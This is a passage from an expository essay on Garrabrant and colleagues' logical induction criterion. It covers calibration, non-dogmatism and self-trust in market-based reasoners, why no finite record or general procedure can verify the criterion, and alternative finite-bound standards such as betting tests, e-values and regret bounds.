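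Similarly, if every program on an efficient list halts, the price of "the nth program halts" approaches $1. If none of them halts, the axioms may be unable to prove it, but the price on day n of "the nth program halts within Ack(n,n) steps" still approaches $0.

### Prices that fit together

On day n, a logical inductor assigns prices to the slow program's three possible outputs for input n. The sum of these prices approaches $1 as n grows, which meets the requirement from *Inductive Coherence*. However, provability induction doesn't settle which output the program prints on a given input.

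If the total price of the three shares kept returning to $1.10, a trader could sell one share in each sentence and wait until the process had published enough to show that exactly one of them pays. The trader would owe $1 and keep 10 cents, whichever output the program printed. If the total kept returning to 90 cents, the trader could buy all three shares instead.

The same holds for any efficiently listable family of linear relations between sentences. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true. The reasoner eventually keeps the sum of each group's prices close to $3, even while it has no idea which three are true. If it discovers that one sentence is probably false, the other six prices have to rise.

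Prices can satisfy these relations and still be uninformative. For example, a reasoner that prices each of the slow program's three possible outputs at a third of a dollar satisfies the rule about sums. If some efficient method predicts the output better than these prices do, other traders will force the reasoner to take that method into account.

### Ten per cent for a digit of pi

Not all sentences of the form "digit number Ack(n,n) of pi is a 7" are theorems, and no known pattern separates the true ones from the false ones. For such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues define a form of pseudorandomness. A list of sentences, each of which the axioms prove or refute, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences approaches p on every infinite selection an efficient rule can make. The rule may give sentences fractional weights and may use the market's prices, as long as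 the weights vary continuously with the prices.

If a sequence of sentences can be listed efficiently and their truth values are pseudorandom with frequency p, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the nth sentence on day n approaches p as n grows. For sentences of the form "the nth digit of pi is 7", p would be 10%.

Suppose the price kept falling to 8 cents or less. A trader could buy one share at that price, wait for the process to settle the sentence, and then buy another. In the long run, about a tenth of its shares would pay $1, so it would make at least 2 cents per share on average. An early run of bad luck would cost only a finite amount. Unlike the earlier trader, who bought a share every day, this one holds at most one unsettled share at a time, so its possible losses are limited.

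Provability induction is a special case of this theorem. Every sentence selected from a list of theorems is true, so the list is pseudorandom with frequency 1.

The 10% figure assumes that the digits of pi are pseudorandom in this sense, which nobody has proved. If an efficient method could predict the digits, the reasoner would have to learn to use it. The theorem also applies only in the long run, over an infinite sequence of digits. A logical inductor can be nearly certain for a very long time that the digit at position 10^100 is a 9, even without any reason to be.

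### Calibration and the growing clusters

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a sensible reasoner's mathematical beliefs look very badly calibrated, even though calibration seems a natural way to judge them.

"Logical Induction" describes an endless list of sentences arranged in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster is equivalent to "the Ack(k,k)th digit of pi is even", where Ack is the Ackermann function, so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. A reasoner that can't predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of about 50%.

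When each cluster ends, it contains just over 90% of all the sentences listed so far. Either more than 90% of those listed sentences are therefore true or fewer than 10% are, and the reasoner has given every one of them 50%.

Suppose the ninth cluster is false and the tenth, which has a billion sentences, is true. Through the tenth cluster, the proportion of true sentences climbs from below 10% to above 90%, but it is between 40% and 60% for less than a tenth of the cluster. If both clusters are false, the proportion doesn't come near 50%. The reasoner therefore looks badly calibrated almost all the time, although it had no way to choose better prices.

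The calibration theorem allows for this. Take an efficient list of sentences that the axioms prove or refute, and a range of prices, such as 79 to 81 cents. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n falls within the range on endlessly many days. (The exact statement gives less weight to prices near the edges of the range.)

- If the proportion of true sentences on those days approaches a limit, the limit is within the range.
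- If the proportion never settles down, it still keeps returning to the range, or arbitrarily close to it, forever.

If only 60% of the sentences priced at about 80 cents were true in the long run, a trader could make about 20 cents per share on average by selling shares in them, in batches small enough to limit its losses. When true and false sentences come in clusters, a trader that sells at 50 cents after a long run of false sentences can lose heavily if the sentences in the next cluster are true.

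Scoring the reasoner's probability for each sentence given the truth values of all the earlier ones is not a practical way to remove the problem, because the first n − 1 sentences have 2^(n−1) possible combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that small errors across so many cases would make it impossible to recover a useful price for the nth sentence itself.

A reasoner can also easily fake calibration. If its 80% predictions come true too rarely, it can assign 80% to some sentences it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias, the average difference between a sentence's assigned probability and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). For any efficient selection of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, the bias repeatedly gets arbitrarily close to zero, and if it converges, its limit is zero.

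The bias must approach zero if the selected sentences are sparse enough that an efficient procedure can work out whether each one is true before the reasoner assigns a probability to the next. For the clusters, we could select one sentence, wait long enough for someone to compute the digit, and then select a sentence from a much later cluster. A reasoner that always says 50% eventually looks unbiased on this selection if about half the selected digits are even.

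A broader version of the pseudorandomness theorem also covers the clusters. It considers only selections that limit the total weight on sentences within each waiting period, so a billion copies of the same fact can't count as a billion pieces of evidence. If no efficient method predicts whether the digits are even, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents.

### Open minds about independent sentences

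If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism.

If a market meets the criterion, the price of an independent sentence can't approach $0 or $1. If the price fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend less than $1 in total, but the number of shares it held would grow without limit. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which every share paid $1. A trader could exploit a price that approached $1 by selling shares in the same way.

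The claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent is one such sentence. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic learns to expect each particular search for a contradiction to fail, but it never becomes certain that every search will fail. The theorem doesn't require the limiting price of the consistency claim to be high.

If the shortest program that prints an independent sentence is k bits long, the sentence's limiting price is at least C × 2^(−k), where C is a positive constant fixed for each reasoner. Such a sentence that takes 100 bits to specify could therefore have a limiting price of less than C × 10^(−30).

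Non-dogmatism also extends to infinite lists of axioms. For any consistent set of axioms that a program can list, a logical inductor's limiting probability that the first n axioms all hold stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. By contrast, a reasoner that gave each of infinitely many axioms of set theory an independent 50% chance of being true would give them zero probability of all being true together.

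These results also connect logical induction with ordinary prediction. If the language includes a series of yes-or-no statements that the axioms don't constrain, such as records of future observations, the limiting prices predict these statements at least as well as the universal semimeasure, up to a constant factor. The universal semimeasure, from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, is an uncomputable ideal predictor that does as well as any computable predictor, again up to a constant factor.

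A logical inductor over arithmetic eventually prices every theorem close to $1, but non-dogmatism implies that no program can calculate deadlines for all of them. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then determine whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its prices after the deadlines for smaller and smaller margins. If the sentence was a theorem, we would find a proof. If it was not, its limiting price would be below $1 by non-dogmatism, so we would eventually find a price outside the margin after the deadline. No program can determine whether every sentence of arithmetic is a theorem, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

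### Learning without Bayes' rule

A classical Bayesian who learns E changes the probability of every sentence A to P(A and E) ÷ P(E), its earlier probability given E. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) describes this way of updating as rigid. It sets the probability of E to 1 and leaves all probabilities conditional on E unchanged.

One could try to apply the same rule to mathematics by treating proofs as evidence. *The two update problem part 2* considers a reasoner that starts by treating all sentences as independent, each with probability 1/2, and then updates on the proofs it finds. If it proves "A implies B", for example, it rules out the case where A is true and B is false. Three equally likely cases remain, so the probability of B rises to 2/3 and that of A falls to 1/3. But the assumption of independence prevents this reasoner from generalising. After a thousand runs of the slow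 program, it has learned nothing about the next run unless a proof connects them.

A logical inductor need not follow Bayes' rule from one day to the next. Suppose that on day 50 it prices E at 50 cents and "A and E" at 20 cents, so its price for A given E is 40 cents. If the deductive process publishes E on day 51, a Bayesian who learned nothing else would move A to 40 cents. The logical inductor may move A to a different price because it has also had another day to compute. In LIA, the market maker searches for a new list of prices each day instead of conditioning the old list on the new theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) say that this mechanism is "not very transparent" and may have a more principled account.

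Bayes' rule can be used to add axioms to a logical inductor. If we condition its prices on E each day, the resulting market is a logical inductor over the original axioms plus E, provided the enlarged axioms are consistent. Someone could therefore start with a logical inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic and add them by conditioning, even though there are infinitely many.

The proof turns a trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the original market. In the example above, the trader can buy one share in "A and E" for 20 cents and sell 0.4 shares in E for the same amount. If E is false, all the shares are worthless and the trader loses nothing. If E is true, the trader gains 60 cents if A is true and loses 40 cents if A is false, as if it had bought A at 40 cents.

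Early conditional prices can be absurd. On day 17, the reasoner might price "A and E" at 12 cents and E at 1 cent, because it has not yet learned how the two are related. Dividing the first price by the second gives A a probability of 1,200% conditional on E, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap conditional prices at $1.

A Bayesian's current beliefs also equal the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will point to a particular person should suspect that person today. Logical inductors come to satisfy a version of this rule. Suppose a rule that is not too slow to compute assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. Then for any efficiently computable list of sentences, the difference between the nth sentence's price on day n and the reasoner's expectation that day of its price on day f(n) approaches zero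 as n grows.

Garrabrant and colleagues define this expectation as the average of the current prices of n sentences: "the future price is above 0", "the future price is above 1/n", and so on up to (n − 1)/n. Suppose a sentence costs 30 cents today, but the reasoner expects it to cost 40 cents on day f(n). A trader can buy a share in the sentence for 30 cents and sell 1/n of a share in each of the n sentences for a total of 40 cents. On day f(n), the trader sells that first share for roughly what it owes on the others and keeps about 10 cents.

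Like a Bayesian, a logical inductor respects conditional bets and can't predict which way its own beliefs will move. But the criterion doesn't impose the Bayesian rule that determines tomorrow's probabilities from today's and the new evidence. An observer who knows what a Bayesian has learned can check a single update, whereas no change from one of a logical inductor's price lists to the next can, by itself, violate the criterion.

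Some philosophers had already proposed loosening Bayes' rule. Huttegger, working in the tradition of Richard Jeffrey's "radical probabilism", argues that Bayesian ideas about consistent learning still apply when a learner has much more limited information than the classical theory assumes. A logical inductor is a natural example, since it can change its beliefs by thinking for longer, without becoming certain of any particular sentence.

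### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Sentences of arithmetic can describe a logical inductor's own program, so the inductor also has beliefs about its own prices. These beliefs eventually become accurate. For example, if the price of the nth sentence on day n is always between 45 and 55 cents, then the price on day n of the claim that this price is between 40 and 60 cents approaches $1 as n grows.

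Self-referential sentences are harder. Suppose the earlier sentence about its own price on day n used a threshold of 80 cents instead of 50. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows. If the price kept straying well away from 80 cents, even a continuous trader could tell whether to buy or sell.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 tomorrow morning. If your confidence rises above 80%, you have reason to lower it, and if it falls below 80%, you have reason to raise it. When the price of such a claim is close to 80 cents, continuous traders can't react sharply enough to tell whether it is above or below. The price must also fall just below 80 cents often enough that the proportion of true sentences keeps returning to about 80%.

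Logical inductors also learn to trust their future beliefs. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it should give the sentence at least 95% under that supposition. Even if it currently thinks the sentence is unlikely, it expects any future change of mind to have a good reason.

A reasoner can't trust its future beliefs without exception. Take the sentence "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents", and suppose that its price on that day will be 50 cents or more. The sentence is then false, so the reasoner should give it a probability near 0% under that supposition. A logical inductor learns to do this. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff with a gradual one, which gives a future price more weight the further it is above the threshold. With that change, the reasoner can trust its future beliefs in general and still recognise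 where a self-referential sentence will make those beliefs unreliable.

### What the criterion leaves out

A logical inductor over arithmetic cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition. Even in the limit, it is not certain that the slow program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input.

The criterion also doesn't require sensible answers to questions about what would follow from a false mathematical claim. A mathematician who was asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might have mentioned elliptic curves with certain unusual properties. Once the theorem was proved, any answer was logically valid, because everything follows from a contradiction. A logical inductor's conditional prices may well be reasonable before the deductive process rules out the false claim, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem that guarantees this, since the price of the false claim falls to zero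 in the limit.

*Logical Induction* claims only partial success on the problem of old evidence. A logical inductor gets better at finding patterns in facts it already has, so an old observation can support a new idea. But LIA finds its ideas by going through every efficient trader in turn, which does little to explain how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

The criterion also doesn't require a reasoner to use computation efficiently. A reasoner can meet it while using vast amounts of computation on sentences that nobody cares about. A user who wants to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture) can't direct LIA towards that question. Savage wanted a theory that would weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits, and logical induction doesn't provide one. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could choose what to work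 on, using a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which other facts are relevant, but they call this idea purely speculative.

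## Whether a reasoner can be shown to meet or fail the criterion

Anyone who wants to rely on the properties of logical inductors must first establish that a given reasoner is one. Examining a record of its prices never settles the question, but studying its program sometimes does. No method works for every program.

### Any finite record can go either way

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days does not affect whether it meets the criterion, so a reasoner that priced every sentence at $0 on day 23 could still be a logical inductor.

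To see why, suppose that two markets, Old and New, have the same prices from day 24 on, and that some efficient trader exploits Old. We can turn this trader into one that exploits New. The new trader does nothing for 23 days. After that, it places the orders that the original trader would have placed in Old. Those orders may depend on Old's early prices, so the new trader's program includes a table of them. (With LIA this is easy, because each day's list has only finitely many prices above $0.)

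From day 24 on, the two traders buy and sell the same shares at the same prices. If the original trader bought and sold 40 shares over the first 23 days, it made or lost at most $40 on them, because a share's price and its payout both lie between $0 and $1. The two traders' net worths therefore never differ by more than $40. If the original trader was never worth less than −$5, the new one is never worth less than −$45, and neither trader's net worth has an upper bound. So the new trader exploits New. The same argument works with the markets swapped.

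No finite record of a reasoner's prices can show whether it meets the criterion. Suppose the record covers a million days. If the reasoner uses LIA's prices from the next day on, it will differ from LIA on at most a million days, so it will meet the criterion. If it instead prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, it will fail. Either could follow any such record, so a verdict based only on the recorded prices would be the same in both cases and wrong in one. Choosing each question in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because the tester has still seen only finitely many days when they stop.

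Coherence is a more demanding standard than the logical induction criterion, but a finite record can show that a reasoner has violated it. For example, a reasoner that prices "1,000,003 is prime" at 10 cents violates coherence, because a thousand divisions prove that the number is prime. No finite record can show that a reasoner meets or fails the logical induction criterion, just as no finite stretch of digits can prove or disprove that pi is normal. A physical machine eventually breaks down and leaves only a finite record, so nothing it does in its lifetime can violate the criterion.

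A record can still be good evidence that a reasoner is sensible, but only by some other standard, such as how well calibrated the reasoner was over the recorded days.

### No deadline for a theorem

One way to make the criterion testable would be to add deadlines, so that a tester could declare a breach if a theorem still cost less than 95 cents after its deadline. As the previous section showed, no program can calculate correct deadlines for every theorem and every margin, because such a program would let us determine which sentences are theorems. Infinitely many theorems must miss any computable set of deadlines. If only finitely many did, we could write those into the program as known theorems and use the deadlines for the rest.

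The same limit applies to provability induction. A list that repeats one theorem forever is efficiently computable. So if a program could calculate when a logical inductor's prices on each efficiently computable list of theorems come within a given margin of $1 and stay there, it could also calculate this for each individual theorem, which is impossible.

Looser deadlines fail too, and they fail for every computable market. Suppose that after its deadline, each theorem only has to cost more than 50 cents, and each refutable sentence only has to cost 50 cents or less. We can adapt the program Contrary to defeat any computable schedule of this kind. The new version does the following:

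1. It looks up the deadline for the sentence "this program prints 0".
2. It computes the market's price for that sentence on the day after the deadline.
3. It prints 1 if the price is above 50 cents, and 0 otherwise.

A transcript of the run proves which number the program printed, and the market's price was on the wrong side of 50 cents after the deadline. Missing a deadline like this isn't a sign of bad reasoning, because the program can't finish until it has computed that day's price, so the reasoner couldn't run it to the end before setting the price.

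### Reading the source code

With the source code, a tester can reason about all future days at once. But we can use the halting problem to show that no method can decide for every program whether it meets the criterion. For any program Q, we can build a market that runs Q for n steps on day n. Until Q halts, the market uses LIA's prices. Once Q halts, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever.

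If the axioms are consistent, this market meets the criterion exactly when Q never halts. A method for judging every market would therefore determine which programs halt, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

A tester can confirm the failures among these markets by running each Q until it halts. Now suppose we swap the two phases, so that the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents until Q halts and uses LIA's prices from then on. This market meets the criterion if Q halts, because the bad prices last only finitely many days, and fails if Q never halts. A tester can therefore confirm the passes among the swapped markets but not the failures. Together, the two sets of markets show that no procedure can confirm every pass, and none can confirm every failure.

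For some individual markets, ordinary mathematics also can't prove that the market meets the criterion. Let Q search for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove almost all the theorems mathematicians use. If ZFC is consistent, Q never halts and the first kind of market meets the criterion. But ZFC can't prove that it does, because this would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

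### Counting the quantifiers

Logicians rank questions like these by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate when someone writes them out in full.

| Claim | Written out |
|---|---|
| A program halts | There is a step at which it stops. |
| A program never prints 5 | For every step, it does not print 5 at that step. |
| A program halts on every input | For every input, there is a step at which it stops. |
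| A number is normal | For every block of digits and every margin, there is a position such that, for every later position, the block's frequency so far is within the margin of what it should be. |

A tester can confirm the first claim in finite time if it is true, and can refute the second if it is false. For the third claim, no general procedure can do either.

The logical induction criterion has the same form as the claim about normality. A market meets it if, for every efficient trader, at least one of these is true:

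- For every floor, there is a day on which the trader's plausible net worth falls below it.
- There is a ceiling such that, for every day, the trader's plausible net worth stays at or below it.

A program can check any single day, because the trader's orders up to then involve only finitely many sentences. The second condition has the form "for every trader, there is a ceiling such that, for every day...", and the first condition has no more quantifier alternations. The criterion is therefore at or below Π₃ (pi-three), the level of claims with three alternating quantifiers that start with "for every".

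The criterion appears to have no published classification, but a variation on LIA shows that it can't belong to any lower level. The variation uses an infinite list of programs, Q_1, Q_2, Q_3 and so on, each of which runs forever and may print a symbol from time to time. If Q_k prints a symbol on day n, the trading firm leaves out trader k and every later trader that day. If several programs print on the same day, the lowest-numbered one determines which traders are left out.

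Suppose first that every program prints only finitely many symbols. Each trader then misses only finitely many days, which changes its net worth by a limited amount. The proof for LIA still works, so the market meets the criterion.

Now suppose some of the programs print forever, and let Q_k be the first. On infinitely many days, the firm includes only the traders before trader k. An efficient trader can write out these traders' orders, find a tautology that doesn't appear in them, and offer to buy up to one share in it, buying less the more it costs. The market maker prices sentences that the firm doesn't trade at $0, so on each of those days the trader gets a share worth $1 for nothing. On other days it may pay more, but it never loses money on a tautology. It therefore exploits the market.

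The market meets the criterion exactly when every program on the list prints only finitely many symbols. Any Π₃ question can be turned into a question about such a list, so judging whether markets meet the criterion is as hard as answering any Π₃ question. Even a tester who could tell whether any program halts, and who could change each verdict any finite number of times, would settle on the wrong verdict for some market or never settle on a verdict for it.

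### If the axioms contradict each other

The criterion uses plausible worlds to value a trader's shares, so it requires at least one to exist. Suppose the deductive process publishes a sentence on day 400 and its negation on day 1,000. Both can't be true in the same world, so no plausible worlds exist from day 1,000 on.

The market in the earlier example sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day is worth $499.50 on day 999. The definition includes no net worths after that day, so $499.50 is the most this trader is ever worth. Net worths also end on that day for every other trader, whatever the market. Garrabrant and colleagues note in one of their proofs that no trader can exploit a market in this situation. Every market therefore meets the criterion, including one that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0 forever.

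Meeting the criterion is informative only if the deductive process never contradicts itself, which is why the theorems about logical inductors assume consistent axioms. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but relying on this proof requires trusting ZFC. A logical inductor becomes confident that longer and longer searches for a contradiction will fail, but that confidence can't justify the assumption, because the theorem that guarantees it already assumes consistency.

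A faulty proof checker is a more realistic danger than an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic, which few mathematicians worry about. A deductive process never withdraws a sentence, so if a bug let through one false equation and the process later published its refutation, every market would meet the criterion, including those that had seemed certain to fail. An observer could spot the contradiction once it appeared, but could never confirm from the published lists alone that none would appear.

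### Proofs about particular designs

No method can determine, for every program, whether it halts, but programmers often prove that a particular program does. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a particular market, LIA, meets the criterion. They could do this because they designed the algorithm with the proof in mind, an advantage that a tester lacks when given an unfamiliar program.

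The theorem about finite changes makes some of these proofs easier. A designer could replace LIA's prices for the first thousand days with hand-picked ones, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues use the theorem to prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom E produces another logical inductor. Conditioning involves dividing by the price of E, which causes problems on days when that price is close to zero. If E is consistent with the other axioms, its price stays above some positive number on all but finitely many days, so the researchers can change the price on the other days and prove the result for the corrected market.

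One can also prove that a design fails. Constant prices fail, for example, and so does any market whose program runs in polynomial time. A tester who proves a polynomial limit on a program's running time can therefore conclude that it isn't a logical inductor without looking at its prices. This excludes most practical programs, however well they reason.

A regulator or customer could ask a program's supplier for a proof that it meets the criterion. Checking the proof would take finite time, even if finding it had taken years. Accepting only programs with such a proof would exclude some genuine logical inductors, such as the market that searches for contradictions in ZFC. But as long as the axioms used in the proof were true, no market that fails the criterion would be accepted.

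### Guarantees without rates

Even with such a proof, a user wouldn't know whether to trust today's prices. Mercier and colleagues raise a similar objection to coherent probabilities that are only limit computable. But they think it is too quick to dismiss all long-run guarantees with Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, because scientists routinely use long-run results in statistics.

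Mercier and colleagues argue that statistics differs because it also provides rates of convergence. If a pollster estimates the share of voters who support a policy from a random sample of 10,000 people, the typical error is at most half a percentage point, and quadrupling the sample halves it. The pollster can therefore decide in advance how many people to ask. Someone who computes a limit computable probability has no comparable way to decide when to stop, and Mercier and colleagues argue that, for finite beings, falling just short is no better than falling far short.

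They don't discuss logical inductors, but their objection applies directly to a logical inductor's limiting prices, which are coherent and limit computable. Garrabrant and colleagues list "uncomputable convergence bounds" among the weaknesses of their approach.

A defender could reply that nobody needs the limiting prices, because a logical inductor's program computes each day's prices exactly, and traders try to exploit those daily prices. Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that in some sense learns logically, and suggest using worlds that need not be consistent. A logical inductor's daily prices fit this description quite well. But the theorems about daily prices don't give rates either, so this reply answers only part of the objection.

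The defender can also point out that no computable reasoner could meet a convergence rate that covers every sentence, because the program that checks its own deadline is a counterexample to any such rate. Statisticians get convergence rates by making assumptions. The average of independent draws from a fixed distribution approaches the true average whenever the true average is finite, but it can do so arbitrarily slowly unless we also limit how much the draws vary. Similar assumptions might give rates for logical uncertainty, for example if we consider only sentences with short proofs.

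I think this is a fair reply to the demand for universal rates, but it doesn't rescue the criterion.

The theorem about finite changes shows that a logical inductor's prices can be arbitrary for the first million days. The criterion therefore can't imply a convergence rate for any class of sentences, however easy, and any such rate has to come from a particular algorithm.

LIA does give some numerical bounds. The trader from the previous section that enforces provability induction for the slow program buys at most one share at a time, for 95 cents or less, so it always has less than $1 at risk. If a designer who cares about this program puts the trader first on LIA's list, the trader's winnings stay below 3 × 2² = $12, by the calculation used earlier for trader 3. It makes at least 5 cents on each share, so it buys fewer than 240 shares in total.

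This limits how many mistakes the trader can catch, but not how long they go on. The trader may have to wait years for the process to confirm each sentence, and LIA can misprice any number of others in the meantime. The limit is also twice as high for each trader as for the one before it on the list.

Polynomial time is also a long-run notion. Adding a billion steps to each of a program's first thousand runs doesn't change whether it runs in polynomial time, so no finite set of timings can settle the question. Computer scientists still find the notion useful, largely because a proof that a program runs in polynomial time usually provides an explicit polynomial, often a small one. A proof that a market is a logical inductor need not provide comparable numbers, and any it does provide may be astronomical.

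Garrabrant and colleagues defend their work mainly as a guide to better methods. They compare it to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which is uncomputable. That predictor consults many experts, rewards those that predict well and penalises complicated ones, and versions of this basic approach are common in machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues also expect reliable systems to be easier to build if designers can relate their shortcuts to an algorithm that behaves well in principle.

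"Logical Induction" (2016) suggests an experiment in which someone would choose a narrow subject, write a collection of very fast traders, and use standard approximation methods to find prices at which the traders roughly balance. The paper left open whether such a program would learn logical patterns well. Its proof wouldn't cover the program, which would use a limited set of traders and only approximate the market maker's prices. The program's designer would have to prove separate guarantees or measure how well it performs.

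## Standards with finite bounds

A practical program inspired by logical induction would need numerical guarantees, and *Logical Induction* provides almost none. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task. Other standards for bounded reasoners do better, mostly by covering fewer questions or opponents.

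### What a tester has to fix

The logical induction criterion covers every efficient trader, any finite floor on losses, every day and any amount of profit. To get a verdict in finite time, a tester has to choose:

- a list of traders
- a starting budget for each trader
- a deadline
- a permitted profit

For example, a tester might write 1,000 traders, give each $1, and fail the reasoner if any trader is worth more than $100 in every plausible world on day 10,000. A program can run this test, which also counts early mistakes that the criterion ignores.

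Standards with finite bounds can still miss some bad beliefs. If a reasoner is 99% sure, for no reason, that the digit of pi at position 10^100 is a 9, no trader can collect on a bet against that belief before any realistic deadline. A tester can only test the reasoner on digits that someone will have computed by then.

Incoherent prices are easier to detect. If the reasoner prices the ten possible values of that digit at 12 cents each, a trader is sure to make 20 cents by selling a full set of shares. This trade carries no risk, so a budget that limits only losses would let the trader sell a billion sets. The tester must therefore also cap the size of orders, unless the slightest inconsistency should count as a failure.

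### Testing by betting

Statisticians have worked out how much profit it might be reasonable to permit. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), Glenn Shafer proposes testing a forecaster by betting against its probabilities. The bettor starts with $1 and never risks more than it has. The factor by which it multiplies its money measures the evidence against the forecaster. Shafer suggests that a factor of 5 might merit attention, and that people might consider 100 or 1,000 conclusive.

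Suppose a reasoner prices a long series of claims at 10 cents each, and 20% of them come true. A trader who suspects this should stake a ninth of its money on each claim. If it has $90, it spends $10 on 100 shares. If the claim is true, the shares pay $100 and the trader has $180, twice what it had. If the claim is false, it has $80 left, or 8/9 of what it had. The factors 2 and 8/9 are the trader's probabilities divided by the reasoner's, which are 20% ÷ 10% for a true claim and 80% ÷ 90% for a false one.

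The logarithm of the trader's money grows on average by

0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.0444

per bet. Since ln 100 is about 4.605, the trader needs about 104 bets to multiply its money by 100. No other fixed fraction does better. A trader who stakes 30% each time gradually loses its money, even though every bet is in its favour. Luck also matters a great deal over 104 bets. If 21 of the claims come true, the trader turns $1 into $119, but if only 17 do, it ends up with less than $5.

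If the 10% prices are right, each bet is fair, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and the trader has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. If the chance were 2%, a trader who stopped on reaching $100 would have at least $2 on average, but fair bets keep the average at $1. In general, multiplying the starting money by K is evidence against the prices at significance level 1/K.

Statisticians call the trader's final money an e-value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines an e-value as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The error guarantees of these methods hold however often someone checks the data and whenever the study stops, according to the review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026). A tester could therefore watch a reasoner continuously and end the test at any point.

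One of 1,000 traders may do well by luck. Shafer discusses a scientist who tests 20 chemicals at the 5% level and gets a result only with the last one. In betting terms, the scientist has bet $20 and got $20 back, so there is no evidence of anything. Similarly, 1,000 traders have $1,000 between them, so one trader has to turn its $1 into about $100,000 to multiply the whole pool by 100. Because the money grows exponentially, this takes about 260 bets instead of 104.

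### Sentences that are not random

The 1/K rule applies to random outcomes. Whether 1,000,003 is prime isn't random, but the tester can introduce chance by drawing claims at random from a large collection. If 10% of the claims that the reasoner prices at 10 cents are true, a trader who sees only the prices has at most a 1% chance of turning $1 into $100.

A trader that can read the claims may do better. If the claims are about whether numbers are prime, it can check whether each number is divisible by 3 and bet accordingly, even though the reasoner is right about the collection as a whole. The 1/K rule then holds only if 10% of the claims are true in every group the trader can pick out.

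Without a random draw, a hundredfold gain still means that a rule written in advance gave the actual answers 100 times the probability that the reasoner did. But this isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. A trader with seven answers built into its program can turn $1 into $128 without any skill by putting all its money on seven theorems in turn, each priced at 50 cents. The tester can offset this by giving longer programs less money, since each stored answer takes about one extra bit. If every extra bit halves the starting budget, this trader starts with 1/128 of a dollar and finishes with $1.

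A fuller theory would explain which fixed sequences of answers count as random for an observer with limited computing power. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, suggest that such a sequence should have every property that a bounded expert can check and that random sequences have with probability 1. They knew of no satisfactory way to define this precisely. A precise definition would still describe infinite sequences and wouldn't give a 1/K rule for 104 bets.

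### Regret bounds

Researchers in online learning study forecasters that answer questions one at a time, and compare each forecaster with a list of experts. A forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best expert on the list.

Suppose a reasoner averages the probabilities of 1,000 experts. After each answer, it multiplies each expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to that answer. The probability the reasoner gives to the whole sequence of answers is then the average of the experts' probabilities for it, which is at least a thousandth of the best expert's. So an expert who bets against the reasoner can never turn $1 into more than $1,000. If we measure loss by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the reasoner's regret never exceeds ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Over 10,000 questions, this is less than 0.0007 per question.

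A program can meet this standard with little more computation than it takes to run the experts, and anyone who has the record and the experts' forecasts can detect a violation. But the reasoner has to learn each answer before the next question, which is often impossible in mathematics.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that when answers arrive late, no forecaster's average regret reliably goes to zero, because no forecaster can keep up with both a gambler who always says 100% and one who always says 0%. Their example uses growing clusters of identical questions, like the clusters of pi digits described earlier. A sensible forecaster says 50% and has a squared error of 0.25 on every question. When a cluster turns out to be true, the gambler who says 100% has made no error on more than nine tenths of the questions so far, so that gambler's average error is at least 0.15 lower than the sensible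 forecaster's.

Their algorithm, EvOp, compares experts only on questions spaced so far apart that each answer arrives before the next question. It eventually matches any expert whose predictions are optimal. The bound on how long this can take comes from repeatedly applying a function to its own result, where the function grows at least as fast as the delays. If the answer to the question on day n arrives on day 10^n, three applications lead from day 1 to day 10, then to day 10^10, then to a day whose number has ten billion zeros. The researchers say that calling these bounds weak is an understatement.

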